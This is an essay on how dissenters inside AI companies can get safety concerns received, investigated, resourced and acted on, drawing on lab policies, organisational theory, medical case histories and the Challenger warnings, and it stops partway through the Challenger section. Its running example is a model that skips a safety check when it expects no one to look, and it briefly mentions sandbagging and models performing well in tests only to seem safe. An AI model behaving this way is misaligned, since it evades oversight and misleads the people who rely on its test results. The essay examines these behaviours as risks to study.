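# How dissenters inside AI labs get neglected safety concerns heard

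## What counts as a hearing for a safety concern

Employees and minority experts at companies that build advanced AI systems sometimes believe that the company is neglecting a serious danger. Those who say so, called dissenters here, have to persuade busy managers who are responsible for revenue and launch dates and have little proof from outside the company to go on.

Suppose a researcher at one of the few companies that train the most capable AI models is reading long records of a new model's work two weeks before its release. In eleven of them, the model skips a safety check when its instructions imply that nobody will look at the result. The model has passed all of the company's standard tests, but they are too short to reveal this behaviour. She cannot tell how often it occurs or whether it would ever cause serious harm, and her research lead thinks the eleven records are just a curiosity.

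*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes a harsher version, in which an engineer finds a severe safety flaw, but the research lead wants to release the model anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. The milder version can arise when everyone acts in good faith, and it is harder to resolve because the lead might be right.

### Who decides, and where a concern can enter

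Roughly, research leads decide what to build and study, product teams plan the launch, safety teams test the model and write up its risks, executives decide whether to release it, and the board oversees the executives. The details differ between companies and change often.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's April 2025 rules for severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive or a designee then decides. Company leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them, though the board can reverse the decision. In August, Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its model Astra neared a critical threshold for cyber capabilities. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*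 (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before release.

Responsibility for assessing catastrophic risks has shifted too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that did this work. OpenAI denies this, but nobody disputes that different senior staff now lead work on separate areas, such as biological and cyber risk. It may be unclear who is responsible for a flaw that falls outside those areas.

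Anthropic also leaves the decision with executives. Under the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report, the company's periodic account of the dangers of its models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Approval from those two bodies is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already create much of the risk.

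The researcher could start with her lead or with whoever runs the safety tests. Both companies also have a formal channel, but neither fits her case well because nobody has broken a rule. Anthropic's covers possible breaches of its policy, while OpenAI's covers breaches of its framework and concerns about how the company implements it. The flaw may not even fall under the rules, since OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists "measurable" among the five criteria that a risk must meet before the company fully tracks the capability behind it. OpenAI does have a second tier of research categories for capabilities that do not yet qualify, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

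At Anthropic she might do better by commenting on a draft Risk Report. The company asks staff to point out gaps and weak methods in these drafts, and their feedback goes to the two deciding executives, then to the board and the trust. The timing may not suit her, because Risk Reports come out every three to six months rather than with each release, although a significantly more capable model requires a separate analysis. Since July 2026 Anthropic has committed to showing the unredacted report to at least 200 employees, whereas it previously promised to show it to all staff with regular clearance.

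A dissenter can go straight to the board, but that may not get the concern heard. Many directors work part-time and depend on management for information, as Schuett and colleagues point out, so a concern that managers have already set aside may never reach them. Fixed review points probably help dissenters more. OpenAI's *AI policy window* lists clearer rules for when to escalate concerns, and an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend) that Astra had to pass before wider use inside the company. A scheduled evaluation like this gives dissenters a deadline for submitting evidence and reviewers whose job is to examine it then.

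### Voice, exit, issue selling and whistleblowing

The standard terms for a dissenter's choices come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes two responses to a firm, organisation or state in decline: exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is speaking up inside to change what the organisation does. Loyalty affects the choice between them, since a loyal member is more likely to stay and argue.

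Hirschman described cases in which exit achieved nothing and also crippled voice, because the people who left were the most valuable members or those who cared most about quality. The same could happen at an AI company if the staff most worried about safety leave, because those who remain would have fewer allies and less expertise to draw on.

In a later essay also titled *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman recalled that he had treated exit as generally costless without loyalty, and voice as costly in time, effort and sometimes money. He then described situations where he had underrated voice, including those where its cost turns into a benefit. The assumption of free exit also fits AI companies poorly, since a researcher who holds shares in a company about to go public may have a lot to lose by leaving.

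Some exits are also a form of voice. Hirschman noticed this in the hippies of the 1960s, who withdrew from society so conspicuously that they came close to trying to change it. Resigning with a public explanation, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in September 2026, works similarly.

Issue selling is a term from management research for a narrower kind of voice, in which the speaker tries to get senior managers to give attention and resources to an issue and thinks about how to put it to them. In the example, the researcher might ask a colleague to reproduce the behaviour, find out which of her lead's goals it threatens, and request two days of computing time instead of asking for the launch to be cancelled.

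Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act. It is internal when that person is inside the organisation and external when they are outside it, such as a regulator or journalist. Ethical Systems prefers to reserve the term for external reports in *Internal Reporting*, its guide to research on business ethics. According to the guide, the great majority of employees tell someone inside, and where organisations punish them for it, bad practices tend to get worse until somebody goes to the press or a government agency. The definition here includes danger because scholars usually define whistleblowing as exposing illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices, which leaves out many AI safety concerns where people acting lawfully and in good faith disagree about a risk.

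A public appeal can also be addressed to people inside the lab. In October 2026, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI published an open letter to its board members and internal safety bodies, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns.

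### The four steps of a hearing

None of these terms tells us whether speaking up worked. For that we need to look at what the concern obtains. A hearing has four steps:

1. Received. Someone with the authority to respond knows about the concern and understands what it claims. A message that nobody opens does not count, and neither does a complaint that a manager mistakes for a grievance about workload.
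2. Investigated. Somebody checks whether the claim is true. In the example, a second person runs the model on several hundred long tasks and counts how often it skips the check.
3. Given resources. The company commits staff, computing time or money to the problem beyond that first look, for instance to build a lasting test for the behaviour.
4. Acted on. What the company does changes. It delays the release, retrains the model, limits what the model may do or adds monitoring.

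The steps don't always happen in this order. An executive might delay a launch first and investigate during the delay. A concern can also stall at any step. A company that replies warmly to every message but checks none of the concerns has given them very little of a hearing.

A dissenter can get a hearing without winning. If several hundred runs show that the eleven records came from a fault in the logging software, the concern has had a proper hearing and should stop at the second step. A tactic's success therefore depends on how far it carries a concern that deserves to go further, and on how much it harms the person who raised the concern.

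### Why AI companies are a hard case

Commercial pressure is the more visible difficulty. As of September 2026, Anthropic was preparing a share offering at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was preparing one that reportedly targeted more than $1 trillion, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Employees who own equity, including dissenters, share their company's financial interest. Anthropic concedes in its policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

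Competition adds to the pressure against delaying a release, since a delay may only give a rival the lead. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if capabilities far outstripped safety research. One executive reasoned that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

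This pressure has limits. Anthropic still commits to delay in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead with a highly capable model but no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. OpenAI reports that it has paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards. Managers are not necessarily complacent either. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. More than 1,300 employees of frontier labs also signed a July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. An executive may readily agree with a dissenter that AI could be catastrophic but still doubt that a particular flaw in a particular model is serious enough to delay the release.

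That doubt is hard to remove because external validation is weak. External validation means evidence or endorsement from outside the dissenter's own circle that the concern is real, such as a test result, an incident, or an independent expert's finding. Many of the harms have not happened yet, so there is no accident record to consult. There are few accepted tests, and no agreed level of acceptable risk to compare a result with. Schuett and colleagues add that future systems might behave well during tests in order to appear safe, in which case a good result would be weaker evidence of safety.

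Much of the evidence is also confidential, so the researcher cannot simply send her eleven records to a professor who studies such behaviour. Outside review could fill part of this gap. Anthropic has set out a procedure in which reviewers see almost everything in a Risk Report and may publish their disagreements, but the company describes this as an experiment, in a field without well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

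### Why managers discount warnings

Even a fair-minded manager has reason to treat a warning with caution. Suppose, for illustration, that staff raise 100 warnings in a year, of which 5 are serious and 95 are mistaken or trivial. A reviewer who judges quite well takes up 80% of the serious ones and 10% of the rest, which comes to 4 serious warnings and an average of 9.5 others. Only about 30% of the warnings taken up are serious, so most of the reviewer's work goes into false alarms.

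The table compares three ways in which this could change.

| | Serious warnings taken up | False alarms taken up | Serious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 of 5 | 9.5 of 95 | 30% |
| Reviewer takes up half as many false alarms | 4 of 5 | 4.75 of 95 | 46% |
| Reviewer catches every serious warning | 5 of 5 | 9.5 of 95 | 34% |
| Everyone insists harder, and the reviewer takes up 90% of serious warnings and 20% of the rest | 4.5 of 5 | 19 of 95 | 19% |

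At the starting point, a serious warning is eight times as likely as a false alarm to get through (80% against 10%). Letting half as many false alarms through doubles that ratio to sixteen, while catching every serious warning raises it only to ten. A determined dissenter should worry about the last row. People who are wrong can insist as well as people who are right, so when everybody pushes harder, the reviewer learns less from the pushing.

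Evidence that would look different if the concern were false helps most. The researcher could offer a count from several hundred runs, a colleague's independent reproduction, or a prediction about the model's behaviour that she writes down before the test. Persistence may still get her message read, but it doesn't help the reader distinguish her message from the other 95.

The numbers are made up, and nobody knows the true proportion of serious warnings at any AI company. If it were 20% instead of 5%, two thirds of the warnings the same reviewer took up would be serious. The decision to check a warning should also depend on the possible harm, because a missed danger can do far more damage than a wasted week. If a warning has a 5% chance of being serious, a first check is worthwhile whenever it would avert a harm more than twenty times as great as the burden of checking. On that reasoning,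 a company should briefly check nearly every warning. Delaying a launch is much more disruptive than a brief check, so it needs stronger grounds.

The dissenters in this example are mostly wrong, but they aren't necessarily careless, because a false alarm may feel exactly like a discovery to the person raising it.

### The kinds of evidence, and selection bias

Evidence on what gets a concern through the four steps comes from histories of doctors and engineers whose warnings met resistance, experiments on how minorities sway groups, and studies of how managers in ordinary workplaces respond to suggestions and complaints. Evidence on AI companies themselves comes from interviews with staff, the public record of resignations and joint statements, the law on reporting, and what followed incidents and outside tests.

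All of this evidence is open to selection bias, the error of judging a tactic only from the cases that became known, usually because they succeeded or ended dramatically. The problem is worst in the case histories. Imagine that 200 dissenters fight for ten years and another 200 make their case once and let it rest, and that 10 in each group eventually get what they asked for. If books cover only the long fights that succeeded, a reader would see 10 stubborn people who all prevailed. The reader couldn't tell that 190 equally stubborn people had failed, or that stubbornness had made no difference, because the quiet successes were recorded only in meeting notes.

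Experiments largely avoid this because the experimenter decides who uses which tactic and counts every result, but the stakes are small and the groups often consist of strangers. Surveys and interviews partly avoid it. They can pick up the quiet cases, but they tend to miss people who have already left, and people who never spoke up can't report how their concern was received. The gap may be especially wide at AI companies, since nobody has a reason to write an open letter about a flaw that a team fixes the same afternoon.

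## How challengers in medicine won recognition

Medicine has many of the best-known cases of people who warned of a danger, or proposed a better treatment, and turned out to be right. Ignaz Semmelweis and Stephen Bolsin challenged the hospitals that employed them. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren challenged most of their profession. Frances Kelsey was a government reviewer who could keep a drug off the market herself. They had different evidence, held different posts and threatened different interests, which helps to explain why recognition took less than two years in one case and decades in another.

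### Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s Semmelweis was a junior doctor at the maternity hospital in Vienna, which had two clinics. From 1841, doctors and medical students staffed the First Clinic, and midwives and their pupils staffed the Second. Childbed fever, an infection that can kill women soon after they give birth, was far more common in the First.

Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) point out in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* that the hospital had accidentally set up something close to a randomised trial. It admitted women to the two clinics on alternate days, except at weekends, when they all went to the First, so the two groups were probably alike in age and complications. Semmelweis used the comparison to rule out explanations for the First Clinic's higher death rate. Bad air should have affected both clinics equally, and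 the Second was more crowded. Another theory was that a priest terrified patients in the First Clinic by ringing a bell as he passed through on his way to the dying. Semmelweis asked him to stop, and the death rate did not change.

In 1847 Jakob Kolletschka, a pathologist Semmelweis knew, died after his finger was cut during an autopsy. The findings in Kolletschka's body resembled those in the dead mothers. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students, unlike midwives, were carrying "cadaveric matter" on their hands from the dissecting room to the delivery room. In June he began requiring doctors and students to wash their hands in chlorine before they entered the First Clinic.

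From January to May, about 7.8% of mothers in the First Clinic died. From June to December the rate was 3.04%, compared with 0.97% in the midwives' Second Clinic. In 1848 the First Clinic's rate fell to 1.27%, slightly below the Second Clinic's 1.33%. About 45 of the 3,556 women who gave birth in the First Clinic that year died. At the January-to-May rate, about 277 would have died.

His colleagues did not see the numbers in that form. At the end of 1847 his supporter Ferdinand von Hebra published an editorial with results from only the first seven months. Those months included a bad autumn, when doctors examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb and then examined others, many of whom died. Semmelweis had not yet told staff to wash between patients. After these deaths he did, and he widened his hypothesis to include decaying matter from living people.

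The death rate given for the five months before handwashing was also wrong. Semmelweis's table has 912 births in February 1847, when the true number was almost certainly 312, and the extra 600 births lowered the calculated rate from 7.8% to 5.6%. A drop from 5.6% to 3.0% looked small in a clinic whose monthly rate had ranged from under 1% to over 22% in a single year. Johann Klein, the professor in charge, attributed the drop to natural variation. A Copenhagen professor named Levy agreed, and also doubted that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's fingernails could kill anyone.

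The first results were published too early, when the numbers were still weak. The better results of 1848 might have answered the point about variation, but Semmelweis did not publish them until 1861, about twelve years too late. He later wrote that he disliked polemics and had expected the truth to prevail in time. *Ignaz Semmelweis*, a historical article on his treatment in Vienna, attributes the delay to his sulking over the harassment he had suffered. It says he left his friends to spread the word, and they forgot to mention that living patients could also be a source of infection.

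Semmelweis faced other obstacles. He had no accepted mechanism to offer, because most doctors on the European continent blamed disease on bad air, and those who had seen microorganisms thought illness produced them. His hypothesis also implied that doctors had killed thousands of their own patients and that midwives were safer. Klein had the most to lose. He protested when the faculty voted to set up a commission, without him as a member, to check the results. The ministry intervened, and the commission never started work. Klein then refused to extend Semmelweis's appointment. Semmelweis tried to prove his hypothesis with animal experiments. Seven of nine rabbits showed changes like those in the dead mothers, but he had to break off the experiment, and a second series gave ambiguous results. He left for Budapest in October 1850.

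One clinic acted on his concern. An investigation might then have spread the practice, but the person it threatened blocked the inquiry. The First Clinic kept up the handwashing half-heartedly, and its death rate reached 9.1% in 1854.

Semmelweis found some support elsewhere. According to *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a notice in a medical journal of January 1852, he had presented overwhelming testimony that doctors and attendants carried the disease between patients. Many clinicians in Europe adopted the chlorine wash but rejected his theory. By 1864 Joseph Späth, one of his main opponents, had come to agree with him and remarked that nearly all obstetricians were convinced but few would admit it. Semmelweis died in an asylum the next year, and open doubt probably lasted until germ theory took hold some two decades after his trial of the wash.

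Lynøe and colleagues think Semmelweis would have done better to present handwashing as a procedure that worked, without a theory to explain it. Some clinicians adopted handwashing without accepting his theory, which is good evidence for this view. But leaving out the theory would not have satisfied Klein or Levy, who also disputed his numbers.

### Marshall, Warren and stomach ulcers

In 1979 Robin Warren, a pathologist at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed a corkscrew-shaped bacterium in samples from patients with gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining. Barry Marshall, a doctor in training, joined him, and in 1982 they grew the bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, after somebody left the culture dishes out over a long holiday weekend. In their early study they found it in every patient who had an ulcer of the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach.

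Doctors at the time believed that excess acid caused ulcers and that nothing could live in such an acidic stomach. The bacterium survives by making ammonia, which neutralises the acid around it. Drug companies had a large stake in the older view. Tagamet and similar drugs healed ulcers by reducing acid, but the ulcers often came back. The drugs earned billions of dollars, according to Liberty Unbound, an opinion magazine. But physicians and surgeons with nothing to sell were sceptical too. Walter Peterson, a specialist who was among the doubters, told Good Morning America that Marshall called them the "Acid Mafia" and came across as a zealot.

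The Lasker Foundation's *Gut Feeling* recounts that in July 1984 Marshall, then 32 and working at Fremantle Hospital, had a technician scrape two dishes of the bacteria into beef broth, and drank the mixture. He developed gastritis. This is the most famous part of the story, but it was fairly weak evidence about ulcers, because Marshall was the only subject and did not develop an ulcer. It showed that the bacterium could inflame a healthy stomach, which answered the suspicion that it merely settled in stomachs that were already diseased.

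Controlled trials offered much better evidence, since the theory predicted that killing the bacteria would cure the ulcer. In a trial Marshall ran, ulcers healed in 92% of patients given antibiotics and 61% of those on standard treatment, according to the Bangor Daily News. Other groups got supporting results over the following years. In February 1994 the NIH, the main US medical research agency, held a consensus conference on the question. The panel's statement, *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients who carry the bacterium, twelve years after it was first cultured. Marshall and Warren shared the Nobel Prize in 2005.

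Kimball Atwood, an American physician, has objected that the profession tested the idea promptly and that the story of ostracism is exaggerated. Much of the record supports him. Marshall did fail in his first attempt to present the work and felt very depressed about it, according to *Delayed Gratification*, a history of the episode. But he next spoke at an international workshop on related bacteria in Brussels, where microbiologists immediately began looking for the organism, while many gastroenterologists called the theory preposterous. Some of the twelve years were also spent on necessary work, such as finding drugs that reliably kill the bacterium and waiting to see whether ulcers came back.

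If Atwood is right, Marshall's concern very quickly reached investigation, the second step of a hearing, because he found an audience that had the equipment to check it and no prior commitment to the theory that acid causes ulcers.

### Bolsin and child heart surgery in Bristol

Stephen Bolsin's case is closer to an AI lab employee's, because he worked alongside the people whose results worried him. He joined the Bristol Royal Infirmary as a consultant anaesthetist in September 1988. Surgeons there operated on babies with heart defects, and the government had designated the hospital a specialist centre for this work. Its managers and surgeons wanted to keep that status, and at one stage hoped to add heart transplants.

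A public inquiry into the unit, the BRI Inquiry, later took written evidence from 577 witnesses. Its *Final Report* found that between 1991 and 1995, 30 to 35 more children under one died after open-heart surgery in Bristol than would have died in a typical English unit. The death rate was probably double the national rate. Some of the clinicians said their patients were sicker than average, but the inquiry's experts checked this explanation and rejected it.

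Bolsin told the BRI Inquiry that he noticed early on that operations took longer than at the Brompton, a London hospital where he had seen the same surgery, and that children spent longer on the heart-lung machine. In 1990 he wrote to the chief executive, John Roylance. Bolsin said he meant to tell Roylance that he had seen evidence of a problem in children under one and that Roylance must address it. But a senior colleague who chaired the hospital's audit committee told the inquiry he thought Bolsin was mainly pointing out errors in the hospital's application to become a self-governing trust. The inquiry criticised Roylance for failing to act, but allowed that Bolsin may not have put the concern "sufficiently clearly or strongly", BBC News reported.

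The letter may therefore have failed at the first step. It reached the right office, but its main point was mixed up with another issue, and a chief executive who had made it known that he did not want to hear about problems was unlikely to look for it.

Bolsin then compiled his own audit of deaths in the unit. He should not have needed to, because the hospital was, in the BRI Inquiry's words, "awash with data". The surgeons kept computer records, held meetings about results and sent yearly returns to a national register. But the professor who reported on surgical audit told the inquiry that he had left heart surgery to the register, which he thought the most suitable forum. The government's advisory group assumed that the Royal College of Surgeons or the health authorities were watching, and the college assumed that the advisory group or the hospital was. Nobody had the job of comparing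 Bristol's death rate with other hospitals' and deciding what to do about it.

The inquiry panel described the surgeons as dedicated people who believed in "learning curves" and expected results to improve once a new surgeon or a new building arrived. So the surgeons were not hiding a danger they recognised either. They were harder to persuade because they could see each bad year as a step towards a better one. Roylance also relied heavily on James Wisheart, one of the surgeons.

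By 1995, doubts were serious enough that clinicians met before an operation on a child named Joshua Loveday to discuss whether it should go ahead. It did, and he died. The inquiry began in 1998 and reported in July 2001, almost thirteen years after Bolsin arrived. The panel said that he had been right to persist. By then he was working in Australia because, he said, his part in the affair had prevented him from getting another job in Britain. Hospitals have since trained staff to speak up, and researchers have tested such training in trials. Bolsin did speak up, but no manager was responsible for checking what he said.

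### Kelsey and thalidomide

Frances Kelsey started with the weakest evidence of the four and won the fastest. She was a pharmacologist who joined the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960. About a month later, her supervisors gave her an application from the William S. Merrell company to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors abroad also prescribed for morning sickness. It was the second application she had reviewed. According to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026), she got it because she was the newest person there and her supervisors expected no trouble from a sleeping pill.

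Frances Kelsey thought the thalidomide application was "just too positive", she recalled in UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Much of the support consisted of testimonials from doctors rather than proper studies, and she recognised some of the names from dubious articles. In December 1960 a letter in the *British Medical Journal* linked the drug to nerve symptoms, which gave her a specific danger to ask about. Neither she nor Merrell knew that the drug was harming unborn children when she first held up the application.

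The rules favoured Frances Kelsey less than the usual account suggests, in which the maker had to prove that thalidomide was safe. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, a drug went on sale automatically if the FDA did not respond within sixty days, and to reject one outright she had to be able to prove that it was unsafe. There were also no formal requirements for the data that companies had to submit. But she could find an application inadequate and ask for more information, which restarted the sixty days. Wikipedia's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* describes how she did this repeatedly for over a year while Merrell campaigned aggressively for approval.

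The delay lasted long enough for the harm to become known abroad. Between 1957 and 1962, thousands of children in Canada, Britain and West Germany were born with missing or shortened limbs and other serious defects, but the United States never had a crisis on that scale, according to Smithsonian Magazine. In 1962 President Kennedy gave Kelsey the highest award for federal civil servants.

Kelsey noticed that the evidence of safety was poor and kept saying so, and her position allowed her to block the sale on that basis. She did not have to convince Merrell or be right about the particular harm. If she had worked for Merrell and written the same thing in a memo, the company could have launched the drug on schedule anyway. The question of who had to prove what would also decide the argument among engineers the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch.

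### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Semmelweis waited thirteen years for time to settle the matter. The physicist Max Planck was gloomier, believing that new truths win because their opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested Planck's idea on a large scale instead of relying on famous stories.

"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" studied 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. A text-matching algorithm identified the 3,076 small subfields in which they had recently published. The study matched these with 31,142 similar subfields whose own eminent scientist was still alive, and compared how publications changed in both groups over the years after each death. Since the two groups had followed similar trends until the death, any later gap probably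 resulted from it.

Publications by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while publications by scientists who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Most of the increase came from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's old rivals. The number of non-collaborators' papers among the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%, while the number in the least-cited quarter did not rise.

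Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the stars had been blocking outsiders. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on the panels that award government grants in the five years before they died, and only another three had edited journals. The rise in outsiders' work after a star's death was larger where the star had been more eminent, so it seems that outsiders had preferred not to challenge someone so formidable. Fewer outsiders entered where the star's collaborators held influential positions, though not all of those differences were statistically significant.

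This suggests that a respected research lead can deter challenges without suppressing anyone, because people choose not to raise them. The result gives only modest support to Planck, since the increase was 8.6% and the newcomers mostly added to their subfields without overturning existing work. Azoulay and colleagues counted publications, so they could not determine whether the star had been wrong about anything. They also say it is an open question whether the findings apply to research in companies. The deterrent might well be stronger there, because managers can assign projects and dismiss people, while a professor has no such power over a rival in another city.

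### When scientific movements succeed

In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005) study organised efforts to pursue a research programme that other scientists resist, drawing on both failed and successful movements. They propose that a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the direction of their field. It is more likely to succeed when it has access to resources such as jobs, money and places to publish, when it has settings such as laboratories and conferences where members can recruit others, and when members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of the people they want to win over.

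Scott Frickel said in an interview that scientists take comfort in a largely mistaken belief that the best ideas drive science (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). He said that winning ideas have champions who build alliances. His example was climate change, where good data and a theory to explain them were not enough to change policy.

The propositions fit some of the medical cases well. Marshall found his recruits at a conference of microbiologists. The surgeon Joseph Lister, who introduced antiseptic surgery in the 1860s, won acceptance fairly quickly by spraying the air above the wound. This fit the belief that bad air caused disease and did not imply that surgeons' hands were dirty. Lister also had advantages unrelated to framing, since he published after Louis Pasteur had proposed that microorganisms cause disease.

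Semmelweis is the awkward case because he had high-status allies. Hebra, Josef Skoda and Carl von Rokitansky, three of the most prominent men in Viennese medicine, supported him. One could blame his framing, which probably was poor. But we tend to judge whether a framing fits people's concerns by whether they accepted it, so the fourth proposition can explain any outcome after the fact. Daniel Little, a philosopher of social science, makes a related complaint in *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (Understanding Society, 2014). He thinks Frickel and Gross generalise about helpful conditions rather than offer a general theory, and say too little about how those conditions produce the result.

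The theory is also about whole movements that last for years. It gives a dissenter some reason to look for allies and to ask what a manager cares about, but nobody has shown that these tactics work in a dispute over one product that launches in two weeks.

### Lessons that survive selection bias

All four of these challengers eventually won recognition, but others who had studied the link between bacteria and ulcers earlier did not. In 1940 A. Stone Freedberg of Harvard found curved bacteria in the stomachs of ulcer patients, and his chief told him to stick to cardiology. John Lykoudis, a Greek physician, may have worked out that an infection causes ulcers long before Marshall and Warren, but he never won recognition. Atwood tells his story in Science-Based Medicine's *H. Pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy*. Another contributor to the site, who regularly writes about medical controversies,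 admitted he had never heard of it.

Bolsin's case counts against the most popular moral, that challengers win by refusing to give up, because he persisted for years without getting the unit's results properly examined. Self-sacrifice is no more reliable, since Marshall's decision to drink the bacteria would be little remembered if the trials had failed.

Some lessons are better supported because we can compare cases that were alike in many ways but differed in one. Gastroenterologists and microbiologists heard about the same bacterium from the same speaker, and the microbiologists, who had less invested in the old view, began testing it. This is a good reason to take a concern to someone competent who isn't responsible for the decision being questioned. Semmelweis's two sets of results from Vienna differed mainly in how long he had been collecting them and how well he understood the infection,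 and the first set gave his opponents a reasonable excuse to dismiss him. A dissenter with eleven striking records and an unreliable baseline may do better to wait a few days for a proper count, if the launch date allows it.

More doctors also adopted handwashing than accepted the theory behind it. Even those who could not accept that they had been killing patients could agree to wash their hands in chlorine. Similarly, someone who wants a model's release delayed might persuade managers to add a new safeguard, even if those managers will never agree that they overlooked a danger.

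Kelsey's case is the least vulnerable to selection bias in one respect, because the sixty-day rule applied to every application and every reviewer. Its effect did not depend on an unusual personality, although another reviewer might have let the drug through. But reviewers who withhold approval to demand more data sometimes delay a drug that turns out to be safe and useful, and patients go without it in the meantime. Those reviewers don't receive a presidential medal as Kelsey did, so their cases are easier to overlook. We would need to count those cases before deciding how much of this power reviewers should have.

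### Countable deaths and quick trials

Even in the slowest of these disputes, people could count the harm, which is not possible for many warnings about AI. A rough calculation from the Bristol figures shows how much this helps. An excess of 30 to 35 deaths in five years is about 6.5 a year. If the death rate was double the normal one, a typical unit would have had about 6.5 deaths a year and Bristol about 13. In any three months, a typical unit would have three or more deaths about one time in five by chance, so a worried anaesthetist could prove very little from three months of deaths. Over a full year, it would have 13 or more only about one time in sixty. Someone willing to look could therefore have had good grounds for an investigation within a year or two, which is a long time for the parents but short compared with thirteen years.

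Medicine also had comparison groups and quick tests. Vienna had a second clinic on the same site, and doctors there could try handwashing for a few months without closing either clinic. Doctors could see whether an ulcer had healed. Thalidomide had already harmed children in countries that approved it earlier, so Kelsey only had to delay approval until the news arrived.

Part of this applies to AI companies. A researcher can count how often a model skips a safety check, compare it with an older model and test a fix, which may take days rather than the eighteen months Semmelweis needed. It is harder to show that the behaviour could lead to a disaster that has not happened yet. If a manager says the behaviour is probably harmless, the researcher cannot refute that the way experts refuted the Bristol surgeons' claim that their patients were sicker.

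Kelsey's position in late 1960 is the closest match in medicine to that of a dissenter in an AI lab, because she too did not yet know what the worst harm was or how many people it had affected. The evidence for safety she had been given was weak, and she had the authority to say that it wasn't good enough.

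## Warnings before the Challenger and Columbia accidents

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. All seven astronauts aboard each shuttle died. Engineers had warned of the danger before both accidents. Investigators later published the engineers' memos, emails and testimony, so we can trace each warning almost hour by hour to the point where it went no further.

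### Boisjoly's memo

Two large booster rockets helped the shuttle take off. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them in Utah for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping through each joint.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, had examined the boosters from a launch in January 1985, when the rubber O-rings in their joints were at about 53°F (12°C), the coldest yet. Gas had blown past a primary ring and turned the grease behind it black. He suspected that cold rubber was too stiff to seal the joint in time. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident described a bench test that supported this. Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart, as happens in the joint at ignition. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with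 the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

In June 1985 Thiokol found that a primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed on an April flight, and that the backup had begun to erode. On 31 July Boisjoly warned Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, in a memo that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and people could die. He asked for a team to work on the problem. His boss stamped the memo "COMPANY PRIVATE", according to the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*, and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to the commission.

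The memo still got further than many warnings do. The team first met on 15 August, and four days later managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the history of O-ring damage, but said it was safe to keep flying in the meantime. By October Boisjoly was complaining that management did not support the team. His colleague Robert Ebeling opened a report with "HELP!" and described resistance from other departments. Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should ship no more boosters until it had fixed the joint. He told the commission that he had voiced this view, but "not to the right people."

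Thiokol took three of the four steps. It received the concern, investigated it and gave it some resources, but the shuttle kept flying with the same joint.

### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers learned that it would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. They hurriedly prepared charts for a teleconference with Marshall, as Boisjoly recalls in *Telecon Meeting*. The Presidential Commission took testimony from most of the people on the call.

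Lund presented the engineers' conclusion that the shuttle shouldn't launch with the rings below 53°F. Somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't. Somebody else pointed out that gas had also blown past a ring on a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold launch had left far more soot.

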